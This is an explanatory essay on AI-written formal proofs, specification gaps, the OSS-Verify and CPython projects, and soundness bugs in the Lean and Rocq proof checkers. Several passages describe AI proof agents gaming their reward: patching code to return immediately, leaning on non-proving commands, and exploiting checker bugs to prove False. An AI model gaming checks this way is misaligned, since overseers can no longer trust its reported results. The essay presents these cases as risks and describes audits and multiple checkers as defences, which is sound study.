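A theorem is also worthless if no input satisfies its precondition, because there is then no case to check and every program meets the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became a true theorem.

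The opposite mistake is a specification that no program can meet. A frequent cause in CLEVER was writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". For example, someone specifying a function that finds the largest entry of a list might mean "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest entry" but write "the list is not empty and the result is its largest entry". The written version is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so every program fails.

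An impossible specification at least blocks the proof, and agents can often prove that it is impossible. In the *WybeCoder* (2026) experiments, most of the models did this for 12 specifications in the Verina benchmark. Ye and colleagues made this kind of check a formal part of their benchmark, and it exposed several errors that manual review had missed. They still review the meaning of each specification by hand, because proving that some program can meet a specification does not show that it is what anyone wanted.

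### How to find a weak specification

Weak specifications are harder to notice because the proof succeeds. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, recommends testing them before anyone writes the program. The tester takes inputs whose correct outputs are known and checks that the specification accepts each correct output and rejects altered versions of it.

Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], but also [2] and the empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include every common element. Automated testing found this gap, two more specifications that the experts had mislabelled, and two inconsistent ones that contained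 copying errors.

This method exposes a gap only if the chosen alterations include one that the specification wrongly accepts. Adding a 7 to the result would not have exposed the gap, because the specification correctly rejects [2, 3, 7].

Zhao and colleagues removed one clause at a time from some of their harder specifications and confirmed that each removal allowed unwanted behaviour. This shows that every clause in those specifications is needed, but not that the list of clauses is complete.

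A second, independently written specification can reveal what the first one is missing. The agents in the CLEVER audit wrote their own specification from the English description, without seeing the original, then tried to prove the two equivalent and looked for the reason when they could not. This exposed far more errors than trying to write a program and prove it correct, which revealed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification.

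Comparing two specifications does not always show whether either is right. Both can contain the same mistake. CLEVER's rule treats specifications as equivalent when exactly the same programs satisfy both, so two specifications that no program can satisfy also count as equivalent. In 13 cases, the agents' specification differed from CLEVER's only because the English description had more than one reasonable meaning.

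"Remove duplicates" could mean turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or into [1, 3, 4]. No automatic check can settle which meaning is right, and Lahiri argues that only the user can. The tool TiCoder therefore generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the correct result. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and people can answer such questions much more easily about a list of five numbers than about an operating system.

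Another option is to reuse checks that already exist, as Anthropic did when it turned fuzz tests for 123 libraries into specifications.

### Lean copies of Python's functions

One can also break the program on purpose and see whether its theorem still holds. This became the central check in *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), a project published on 9 November.

CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in unusual cases "Python" means whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang used Claude Opus 5.5 agents to copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including error messages and the way numbers wrap around when they grow too large. The agents ran each copy alongside real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs and corrected any differences. They then proved a property of the copy, and a different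 agent looked for faults in the result.

One of the copied functions counts the numbers in a Python range. To count upwards from lo in steps of a given size, stopping before hi, it computes

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

and rounds the division down. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. CPython has a second, slower version for very large numbers. The agents proved that both versions, and the code that chooses between them, always give the correct count.

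In the project's first attempt, the agents followed instructions to prove at least one thing about every function, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a review passed. The proofs were valid but established almost nothing. For instance, "if this function returns a number, the number is at least zero" is true of the range function, but also of a version that always crashes and one that is off by one when counting down.

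The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy each theorem. In the file that implements Python's types, none of the 142 functions passed the first review, and 135 had passed after the fifth. If a reviewer finds that an accepted proof is wrong about real Python, it withdraws acceptance of that proof and of everything that relied on it. In another file, this reduced the number of accepted functions from 35 to 29 of 39 over several reviews, before the number rose to 37.

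By publication, the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed review. Coverage ranged from 100% of the grammar rules to 10% of the interpreter's core and 9% of the standard library.

All these theorems are about the copies. Tests on 50,000 inputs are good evidence that a copy matches the original, but they can miss rare cases. Andrews and Zhang therefore also run each accepted statement against real Python. This has caught several statements that had valid proofs but were false of Python. The copy of the JSON encoder, which turns Python data into text, assumed that the computer always has enough memory. That assumption fails for a string of 16 terabytes. The proofs for seL4 and libsignal are more closely tied to the running program because they are about its C code or machine code.

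The project has already produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. To attempt a proof, an agent has to work out what a function does in every case, and sometimes it finds a case the function handles incorrectly.

It is less clear how much of this success is due to the proofs. In *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)*, a developer reports more than 575 confirmed bugs after two weeks of systematic analysis of 44 add-on packages for Python. A few hundred bug reports are therefore not by themselves evidence for the value of formal proof. The counts also do not show which method is better, because the add-ons may well be easier targets than CPython itself.

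### Are specifications now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the main difficulty now lies in specifications and models. Their article for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, was partly a response to Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that this does not show the rest of the code is correct, because Claude wrote the model, the specification and the proof, and a proof checker examines only the proof.

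Their best evidence concerns descriptions of existing programs. A research team asked Claude to describe how etcd, a database that runs on several servers, implements the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Specifications have similar problems. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

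They recommend producing the model with a fixed translator, ideally one with its own correctness proof. Correcting a mistake in a translation rule then fixes it for every program, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs, much as Andrews and Zhang did. Kobeissi's experiments with hax, the translator behind libcrux's proofs, suggest that a fixed translator needs just as much scrutiny.

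A verification company has an interest in persuading customers that the hard part still needs experts, but Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, also calls checking specifications the central bottleneck. The CLEVER audit supports both of them. It found more errors in the specifications than cases where the best agents failed to prove a program against a sound specification. The argument is weaker for larger programs. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, the specifications were already written, and the best agent still could not finish 16 of the 43 projects.

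### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Even careful experts leave gaps in their specifications and models. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers cooperate over a network, for instance by keeping copies of the same data. These systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and any server can fail at any time.

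The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. They had specifically searched for protocol bugs and knew of many in mature systems without proofs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | a request that arrives in two pieces crashes the server |
| verification tools | 3 | a badly timed signal lets an incorrect program pass |
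| specification | 2 | no promise to carry out each request exactly once |

The connecting code has no proof, but the proved code depends on assumptions about it. For example, the proof of Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but its connecting code used UDP, which may lose or duplicate messages. If a client replaces a stored value and the network then delivers a second copy of the original message, the server puts the old value back. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the data it requested, after which other requests returned wrong values.

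The errors in the verification tools resemble those that ARIA expects AI systems to find when they search for proofs. The other bugs resemble those found later in lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing lean-zip found errors only outside the proved code.

Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers did not examine the operating systems or the hardware. But the bugs were concentrated in the specifications, connecting code and supporting tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. A team can therefore test these parts much more thoroughly than the rest. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts alone, and the tests automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

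## Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Fuzz tests can serve as specifications, because each one already defines a kind of failure that should never happen. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published OSS-Verify, a project in which Claude proved that existing fuzz tests never fail. Anthropic reports that the work covered over 100 open-source libraries and took a few weeks.

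The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that receives arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. OSS-Verify covers 239 harnesses from 123 libraries. A script generates each theorem from an existing harness, so nobody has to write a new specification, and the AI that writes the proof can't quietly weaken one. But the harnesses were never meant to specify everything a library should do.

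### From a fuzz harness to a theorem

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the method and its main weakness using a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its `open` function attaches a handle to a block of n bytes and sets a position to 0. `read` copies up to a requested number of bytes from that position and moves the position forward, and `close` discards the handle. In outline, the harness calls each function once:

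```
h = open(input, n)
read(h, buffer, 64)
close(h)
```

A fuzzer would run this on millions of inputs. OSS-Verify turns it into a theorem in three steps:

1. A compiler combines the library, the harness and the standard C functions they use into a single program for RISC-V, an openly published processor architecture. The program is statically linked, so it contains all its own code and loads none from elsewhere when it runs.
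2. For C and C++ code, the compiler also inserts the checks that OSS-Fuzz uses. AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory it should not. UBSan stops it when it does something the language leaves undefined, such as letting a signed sum overflow. Errors that might have gone unnoticed now cause a crash.
3. A script combines the machine code with a model of the computer and the claim that the program never crashes.

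The model comes from Theorem and has two parts. The first gives, for each RISC-V instruction, a rule that determines the new contents of the registers and memory from the old ones. The second describes a single-threaded Linux process, which runs only one sequence of instructions at a time. It defines what can happen when the program requests something from the operating system, such as more memory.

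For a program P built in this way, the theorem is:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, and for every operating-system response and memory layout that the model allows, P ends normally.*

"Ends normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorem also rules out endless loops, though a program that takes a year to finish would satisfy it. The number of inputs the theorem covers has more than 150 million digits.

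Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, a harness might compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original data, as the main theorem about lean-zip does.

### What happens when a proof fails

The proof for the invented harness needs only two cases. `read` receives a request for 64 bytes at position 0 and first compares the request with n. If n is at least 64, `read` copies the first 64 bytes, which all exist. If n is smaller, it copies only n bytes. Either way, it stays inside the data, whatever the data contains.

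A machine-checked proof has to derive the same conclusion from individual machine instructions, and a typical binary in the project has about 18,000 of them. Claude writes the proof in Rocq. Lim and colleagues think this works largely because the calls come in a fixed order. Every run starts from a fresh state, so a proof can follow the program from beginning to end with the input bytes left as unknowns, and split into cases wherever the program branches. Loops are harder because one that may run 60 million times needs a claim that stays true in every round, like the one for binary search.

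If the program has a bug that the harness can trigger, the theorem is false, so no valid proof exists. Claude then patches the library, the script generates a new theorem from the patched program, and Claude tries to prove it.

An agent that gets credit for finished proofs could cheat by patching every function to return immediately, since the library would then never crash. The project therefore penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs and audits every patch. A good result would be a proof that the patched library behaves differently only on inputs that made the original fail.

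The project found hundreds of bugs. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Other bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because long inputs slow them down.

File size alone can cause an error. For example, a parser might reserve 64 bytes for every comma in a file and keep the total in a signed 32-bit integer. After 33,554,432 commas the total reaches 2³¹ and overflows, so the smallest file that triggers the bug is 32 MB long. A proof attempt would reveal this bug, because the total can exceed the integer's maximum. If the parser reserved only 16 bytes per comma, the smallest such file would be 128 MB long, and the theorem would be true despite the bug because it only covers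 files up to 64 MB. The developers can raise that limit, generate the theorem again and repeat the proof.

These bugs are better evidence for the method than the 418 reports from the CPython project, because OSS-Fuzz had already tested this code and missed them. As with CPython, though, it isn't clear how many Claude would have found without attempting a proof.

### What the proofs cost

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq in total. That averages 750,000 for each of the 239 harnesses, close to the typical 600,000 that Lim and colleagues report. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines, which would mean over four million per harness and is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

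If a line of proof averages ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, 600,000 lines come to about six million tokens. Failed attempts and reading error messages add to this total, although scripts may generate some of the lines, which would lower it. Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens used among the things that still have to improve. They also suggest reusing proofs between programs that share code. Most C programs need to copy memory, for example, so it makes sense to prove the copying function safe once and reuse the result.

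The reported proof for cJSON, a small C library for the JSON data format, has 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. That ratio is about 70 times as high as the one for seL4's C code in 2009, which was 23 lines of proof per line of code.

But the two ratios have different denominators. cJSON's core has 4,002 lines by Lim and colleagues' count, so the 391 are presumably the part that the harness uses. The proof covers machine code, which also includes standard C functions, start-up code and the inserted checks, all outside the 391 lines. At 630,000 lines, cJSON's proof is about as long as the typical proof for a whole binary, so much of it probably concerns this other code. A more useful ratio is 33 lines of proof per instruction, which comes from dividing the typical 600,000 lines by 18,000 instructions.

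seL4's proof also establishes much more, despite its lower ratio. It covers everything in the kernel's specification, whereas cJSON's shows only that one test doesn't crash. Specialists wrote seL4's proof by hand, so they had a strong reason to keep it short, and its length is a fair indication of the work involved. Length is a poor measure of human effort when Claude writes the proof.

### One order of calls

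The invented library has a bug that its harness cannot trigger. Suppose a program opens a block of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice. On the second call only 24 bytes remain, but `read` compares the request with the full 64 and allows it. It then copies 40 bytes starting at position 40, so the last 16 come from beyond the end of the data.

The program that called `read` used the library correctly, since the library is meant for reading in pieces. The theorem about the harness is still true, because the harness reads only once.

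Lim and colleagues looked at the 32 libraries whose proofs are public to find out how much real harnesses leave out. They excluded one that is an application and two, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, that each offer more than 2,000 functions. Across the remaining 29, an average of 22.1% of a library's public functions appear in the harness. They then had AI agents write broader harnesses, which reached 89.3%.

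| Library | Lines of core code | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the broader harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| bzip2 | 5,871 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| zlib | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| libpcap | 46,453 | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| zstd | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| Varnish | 120,139 | 0.7% | 71.7% |

The 22.1% probably understates how much of the risk the proofs address. One public function can call dozens of internal ones, which the proof covers but the count excludes. Developers also tend to write fuzz harnesses for the functions attackers can reach most easily, those that handle untrusted data. But the figure also overstates coverage in one way, because a function counts as covered even if the harness calls it only once, with one set of arguments.

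### Testing every legitimate use

Lim and colleagues want to replace fuzz harnesses with what they call verification harnesses, which should represent every legitimate way of using a library. In their example, the input is a list of commands. One byte selects `open`, `read` or `close`, and the next supplies a number, such as how many bytes to read. An input can therefore encode two or even twenty reads in a row.

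The harness also has to exclude misuse, such as reading from a closed handle, because a crash caused by misuse is not a bug in the library. AI agents therefore extract rules such as "no read before the first open" from the library's code and documentation, and write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The agents produced 234 rules for the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed the finished harnesses by hand.

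The claim that such a harness covers "every well-behaved client" is overstated, even for the small example. A single byte gives the length of the data, so the harness never opens more than 255 bytes. It reads at most 63 bytes at a time and keeps only one handle open, although the researchers count several open handles as legitimate use. A proof would still cover far more than the original test, but the harness is a specification and, like any other, can be too weak.

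Nobody has yet reported a proof for one of these broader harnesses, and the researchers have released them as a challenge. The proofs are difficult because the library's state now carries over from one call to the next, so each proof needs a statement that every function preserves. Here, the statement is that the position never exceeds n. The faulty `read` breaks it by moving the position to 80 in a block of 64 bytes. For a real library, the statement has to describe many linked data structures, and Claude would have to prove that the machine code preserves it.

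Lim and colleagues also ran the new harnesses as ordinary tests, without a proof, and found new bugs in the open-source libraries, though they give no count. This is the most direct evidence that the original theorems leave real errors undetected.

### Proofs of what a program should do

A library can avoid every crash and still give wrong answers. The project therefore included two proofs of correct behaviour, which OpenNET describes.

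Claude proved that zlib decompression in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. This result is stronger than a round-trip theorem. A compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged pass every round-trip test, but that decompressor can't read a file that another program compressed.

It is also stronger than a theorem about crashes. A zlib file ends with a checksum made from two running totals, A, which starts at 1, and B, which starts at 0. For each byte, the program adds the byte to A and then adds A to B, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 65,521. For the text "ab", whose bytes are 97 and 98, A becomes 98 and then 196, and B becomes 98 and then 294. If a fault changes the first letter to "c", the totals no longer match the stored ones, and the standard requires the decompressor to report an error. A decompressor that skipped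 the comparison would still run without crashing, but it would pass on damaged data.

The second proof concerns a new interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. Claude used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Python has no official definition to compare this description with, so the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

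Andrews and Zhang compared individual functions with CPython, while this test compares whole programs. The test can still miss features that the random generator rarely uses.

zlib and Python were favourable choices because one has a written standard and the other an existing program to compare with. For most of the 123 libraries, somebody would first have to decide what correct behaviour is.

### RISC-V, x86 and Arm

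Few people run these libraries in the form that Claude verified. Anthropic acknowledges that most computers have x86 or Arm processors and load shared libraries at runtime. The binaries in OSS-Verify use the C library musl, while most Linux systems use the larger glibc.

A proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence about the source code, which other versions share, but it isn't a proof about those versions. An x86 compiler can introduce its own errors, and glibc contains different code. Working on machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base only for the binary that Claude verified. The versions people install also leave out the sanitizer checks. Lim and colleagues mention that the proofs establish some equivalence between builds, which helps with the missing checks but not with the change of processor.

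Other groups are closing this gap. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, published in November, cover machine code for 64-bit Arm. On 30 October, the security companies Zellic and V12 released what they believe is the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that this is harder because a simple C program on x86 with glibc tends to execute about ten times as many different instructions before its own code begins as it would on RISC-V with musl. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, while the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor takes 316, with 45 jumps.

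The two companies started in mid-September and had a model of x86 in Lean and a first result about six weeks later. Their theorem has narrow assumptions. For example, the processor must match the one in their own test machine, and the operating system must never refuse a request for memory, so the theorem doesn't cover how the program behaves when memory runs out. The theorem also doesn't rule out a crash while glibc is starting up, and only constrains what the program can do before such a crash. Like OSS-Verify, it covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs.

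The OSS-Verify theorems are about a model with only one thread. This is a serious restriction for servers, which often handle many users at once. Two threads can corrupt shared data if one changes it while the other is reading it, and a single-threaded model cannot express such an error.

### What users still have to trust

An OSS-Verify proof, like any other Rocq proof, depends on the proof checker and the computer that runs it. Lim and colleagues write that users also have to trust that the harness and the theorem express what people want, and that the model of RISC-V and Linux matches real machines.

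Keles welcomes proofs about machine code because one model of a processor can replace separate models of many programming languages. But he calls the remaining trusted part "huge", since an error in the description of a processor or a Linux process could undermine every proof that uses it. Reusing a model also makes it worth checking carefully, for instance by running the same programs on the model and on a real processor. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a similar check for models of software.

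Keles's broader complaint is that AI has made proofs so plentiful that the label "formally verified" no longer implies what it once did. When a proof took specialists years, their reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other researchers examined the result closely. He wants people to name the properties they have proved, and credits Anthropic with stating its limitations. OpenSSL, for example, is among the 32 libraries with public proofs, but the library has over 2,000 functions and the proofs cover only particular test programs.

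### Getting the proved code into use

If Claude had to patch a library to finish the proof, the theorem applies to the patched version. Everyone else runs the faulty version until the library's maintainers accept the patch and users install the update. Maintainers may also fix the bug differently, which changes the machine code, so Claude has to produce a new proof. Every later release also needs a new proof. Lim and colleagues imagine that a project will eventually keep its harness next to its code, and that agents will repair the proof after each change.

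*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted. All 29 libraries that Lim and colleagues measured are under that limit. Adoption depends on the libraries' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers with no obligation to accept a patch from an AI company.

So far, outsiders can run the proof checker and read the theorem only for the 32 libraries with public proofs. They have to rely on what Anthropic and Theorem report for the other 91. Holding a proof back for a while can be reasonable, because a patch shows attackers where the bug is before users have installed the fix.

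## Proving the proof checker itself

The OSS-Verify proofs depend on Rocq's proof checker, and Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal depend on Lean's. Nobody will read millions of lines of proof, so if a checker accepts a faulty proof, the mistake may stay hidden for a long time.

A single error in a checker can make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean has a statement called `False` that should have no proof. If the checker accepts a proof of `False`, anyone can derive in one more step that 1 = 2, or that a faulty program never crashes. A checker is *sound* if it accepts only what follows from the rules of its logic. People who look for soundness errors usually try to prove `False`.

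People seldom run into such errors by accident, but an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may make millions of attempts. ARIA expects such systems to find the errors. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI got Lean's standard checker to accept several proofs of `False`. In December 2025, Kleppmann had thought it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a checker, because a checker is a small program that is itself verified. That describes one checker, Candle, quite well, but it doesn't describe Lean's standard checker.

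### How a small checker works

HOL Light, the proof assistant that Amazon used for its assembly code, has one of the simplest designs. *FASiM* (2020) puts HOL Light's trusted core at about 400 lines of the programming language OCaml. The core defines a type of data called "theorem" and ten rules for making one. For example, one rule takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes the rest of HOL Light as a tower of functions on top of this core. Users and AI agents can add whatever they like to the tower. Their additions still have to call the core to make a theorem, so a bad search procedure can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

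Lean and Rocq treat a proof as a program and the theorem as that program's type. An ordinary programming language has types such as "number" and "text". Lean also has types such as "a ≤ b", and anything of that type is a proof that a ≤ b. The checker works out the type of the submitted proof and compares it with the theorem.

Checking that a proof matches its statement can involve calculation. Someone who wants to prove 2 + 2 = 4 can submit the standard proof of 4 = 4, and the checker has to work out 2 + 2 to see that the two statements match. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* identifies four functions at the centre of Lean's checker. One works out types, two simplify expressions, and one decides whether two expressions are equal in this sense.

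Checking whether two expressions are equal by definition could take an astronomically long time in the worst case, so practical proof checkers use shortcuts. Lean's checker stores the results of earlier comparisons and uses ordinary computer arithmetic for large numbers, which the bare logic builds up from zero one step at a time. Each shortcut needs its own argument that it never leads to a wrong answer, and many soundness errors come from flaws in these arguments.

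### Three kinds of false success

Sometimes an invalid proof succeeds because the checker makes a mistake. In other cases, the checker works properly and people misread the result.

Readers can misread a proof checker's result by overlooking an unfinished step or an added axiom, a statement that the proof assumes without proving. In Lean, a user can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean records it as an axiom. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted. Rute and GasStationManager (2025) discuss one of the model's published solutions to competition problems. The solution relied on `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for theorems that might help but doesn't prove anything.

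The other way is to misread the theorem. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines + on the natural numbers to mean multiplication, and the second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's standard tools report no errors, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. A weak specification can also mislead people, but a careful reader can find the gap in its text.

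### Soundness errors in Rocq

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs in the software, which was formerly called Coq. The list runs from version 8.0 to version 8.20, a period of about twenty years. Of its 56 entries, 49 are fixed errors, six are unfixed errors, and one is a fixed error that probably nobody could have exploited.

Of the 49 fixed errors, 19 were in the parts that evaluate expressions quickly. One of those parts translated Rocq names into OCaml names and could give two different names the same translation, so it could treat True and False as identical. Another part mixed up the cases of a data type when there were more than 256.

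Many of these errors need a deliberately constructed proof. But the developers write that one of them "could be exploited by mistake", and it was found only when someone ran Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, on a large mathematical library. Two of the unfixed entries affect the command that lists a proof's axioms, which in unusual cases doesn't report that the author switched off a safety check, although coqchk rejects those files.

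More errors came to light in 2026. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes one in the part of Rocq that checks that recursive functions terminate. Soundness depends on this check because Rocq could otherwise accept a function that calls itself forever as a proof of `False`. For some groups of functions, Rocq checked each function's calls to itself but not their calls to one another.

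In August, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) and *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) recorded two more soundness errors. CVE numbers identify publicly known security vulnerabilities, so the security industry has begun to handle soundness errors the way it handles security flaws in a web server.

### Soundness errors in Lean

According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported a soundness error in Lean 3's checker. The developers then extended the checker for Lean 4, mainly to make it faster, and this introduced errors.

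Lean's release notes list eight soundness errors fixed in under two months of 2026. The first appears in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and the others in the notes for three later releases, including *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). AI helped find at least five of the errors. Of the three other tools mentioned in the table's last column, Comparator checks an untrusted proof against a theorem that someone else wrote, and nanoda and Lean4Lean are independently developed proof checkers.

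| Fixed | Error | Found by | What still gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | missing check for undefined variables | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator |
| 28 July | missing check in nested data types | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | the newest nanoda |
| 10 August | three further errors | not stated | comparator for two of them; comparator combined with nanoda for the third |
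| 14 September | results of comparisons depended on their order | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
| 14 September | missing check on the type of an expression | OpenAI's internal models | probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | OpenAI's internal models | checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |

The July 22 error was the least serious. A Lean file can contain programs that Lean runs while it reads the file, and a malicious program could use the error to get any theorem accepted. But such a program shares memory with the checker and already had cruder ways to interfere with it. Comparator was designed to withstand this kind of attack.

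The September error about order came from a reasonable shortcut. Lean's equality test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so it might confirm that a = b and b = c but not that a = c. To save time, the checker grouped expressions it had found equal. Its answer about a and c then depended on whether it had already compared both with b. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of `False`.

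The counter error, like the midpoint bug, is an integer overflow. Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when none are left. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a crafted proof could make the counter wrap around, and Lean would reuse memory that the checker still needed.

### The false disproof of Collatz

The 28 July error attracted the most attention. The Collatz conjecture states that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplying it by three and adding one, always leads to 1. On 25 July, Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's checker and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

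According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was in how Lean checks data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. To check such a definition, Lean builds a helper type. The error arose when the surrounding type (the counterpart of the list) had a parameter that none of its own data used. The helper type then omitted whatever the user had supplied for that parameter, so the checker never examined it. A nonsensical expression there was enough to derive `False`.

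nanoda did examine the expression, but it had an unrelated error, and the proof used an expression that this error let through. Someone else had reported the nanoda error, and its developer had fixed it a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Kiran Gopinathan, who ran the lean-zip experiment, reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported it.

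VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates the error as a medium-severity vulnerability. The error mattered in practice because it also worked against comparator, as Lean confirmed.

### Running several checkers on one proof

An invalid proof that passes two checkers usually has to exploit an error in each. Lean FRO lists four checkers for Lean: the standard one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and Lean4Lean in Lean. Anyone can submit a new checker to Lean FRO's public test site. When two checkers give different results for the same proof, at least one has an error, which its developers can then look for.

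The site also contains invalid proofs that every checker must reject. In Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a 128-line file defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for calculating step by step. A correct checker works out the right rule and compares it with the one in the file, but a checker with a bug might compare the file's rule with itself and go on to accept a proof of `False`.

The extra cost is moderate. Carneiro's Lean4Lean takes 20–50% longer than the standard checker and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

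Running several checkers gives less protection if they share mistakes. Lean4Lean also had the Collatz error, because Carneiro copied that part of the design from the standard checker. nanoda had one of the September errors even though it is written in a different language. An attacker with a capable AI can also search for a separate error in each checker and combine them, as the Collatz disproof did. It is still much harder to get a false proof past three or four checkers than past one, if users install the current version of each.

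### Auditing the axioms and the statement

A second checker won't catch a hidden axiom or a misleading theorem, because the proof is valid. Lean and Rocq can both list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard ones, so any other axiom on the list is a reason to look closer.

SafeVerify, a tool on Lean's package index Reservoir, automates much of this. Like comparator, it compares the AI's file with one in which the user has stated the theorems, and it rejects any axiom outside the standard three. It doesn't recheck the libraries that the AI's file imports, and users are responsible for compiling that file in a sandbox.

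The theorem "1 + 0 = 0" would fail such a comparison if the user's file gave + its usual meaning, but somebody still has to read that file. Adams complained in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that even for famous proofs there was no accepted process for such checks, and not much concern about the lack of one. He proposed that independent auditors do the checks, and used the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, to show how.

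### Candle: a verified checker down to machine code

Independent checkers and audits make errors less likely to go unnoticed. A proof about the checker can rule out most of them.

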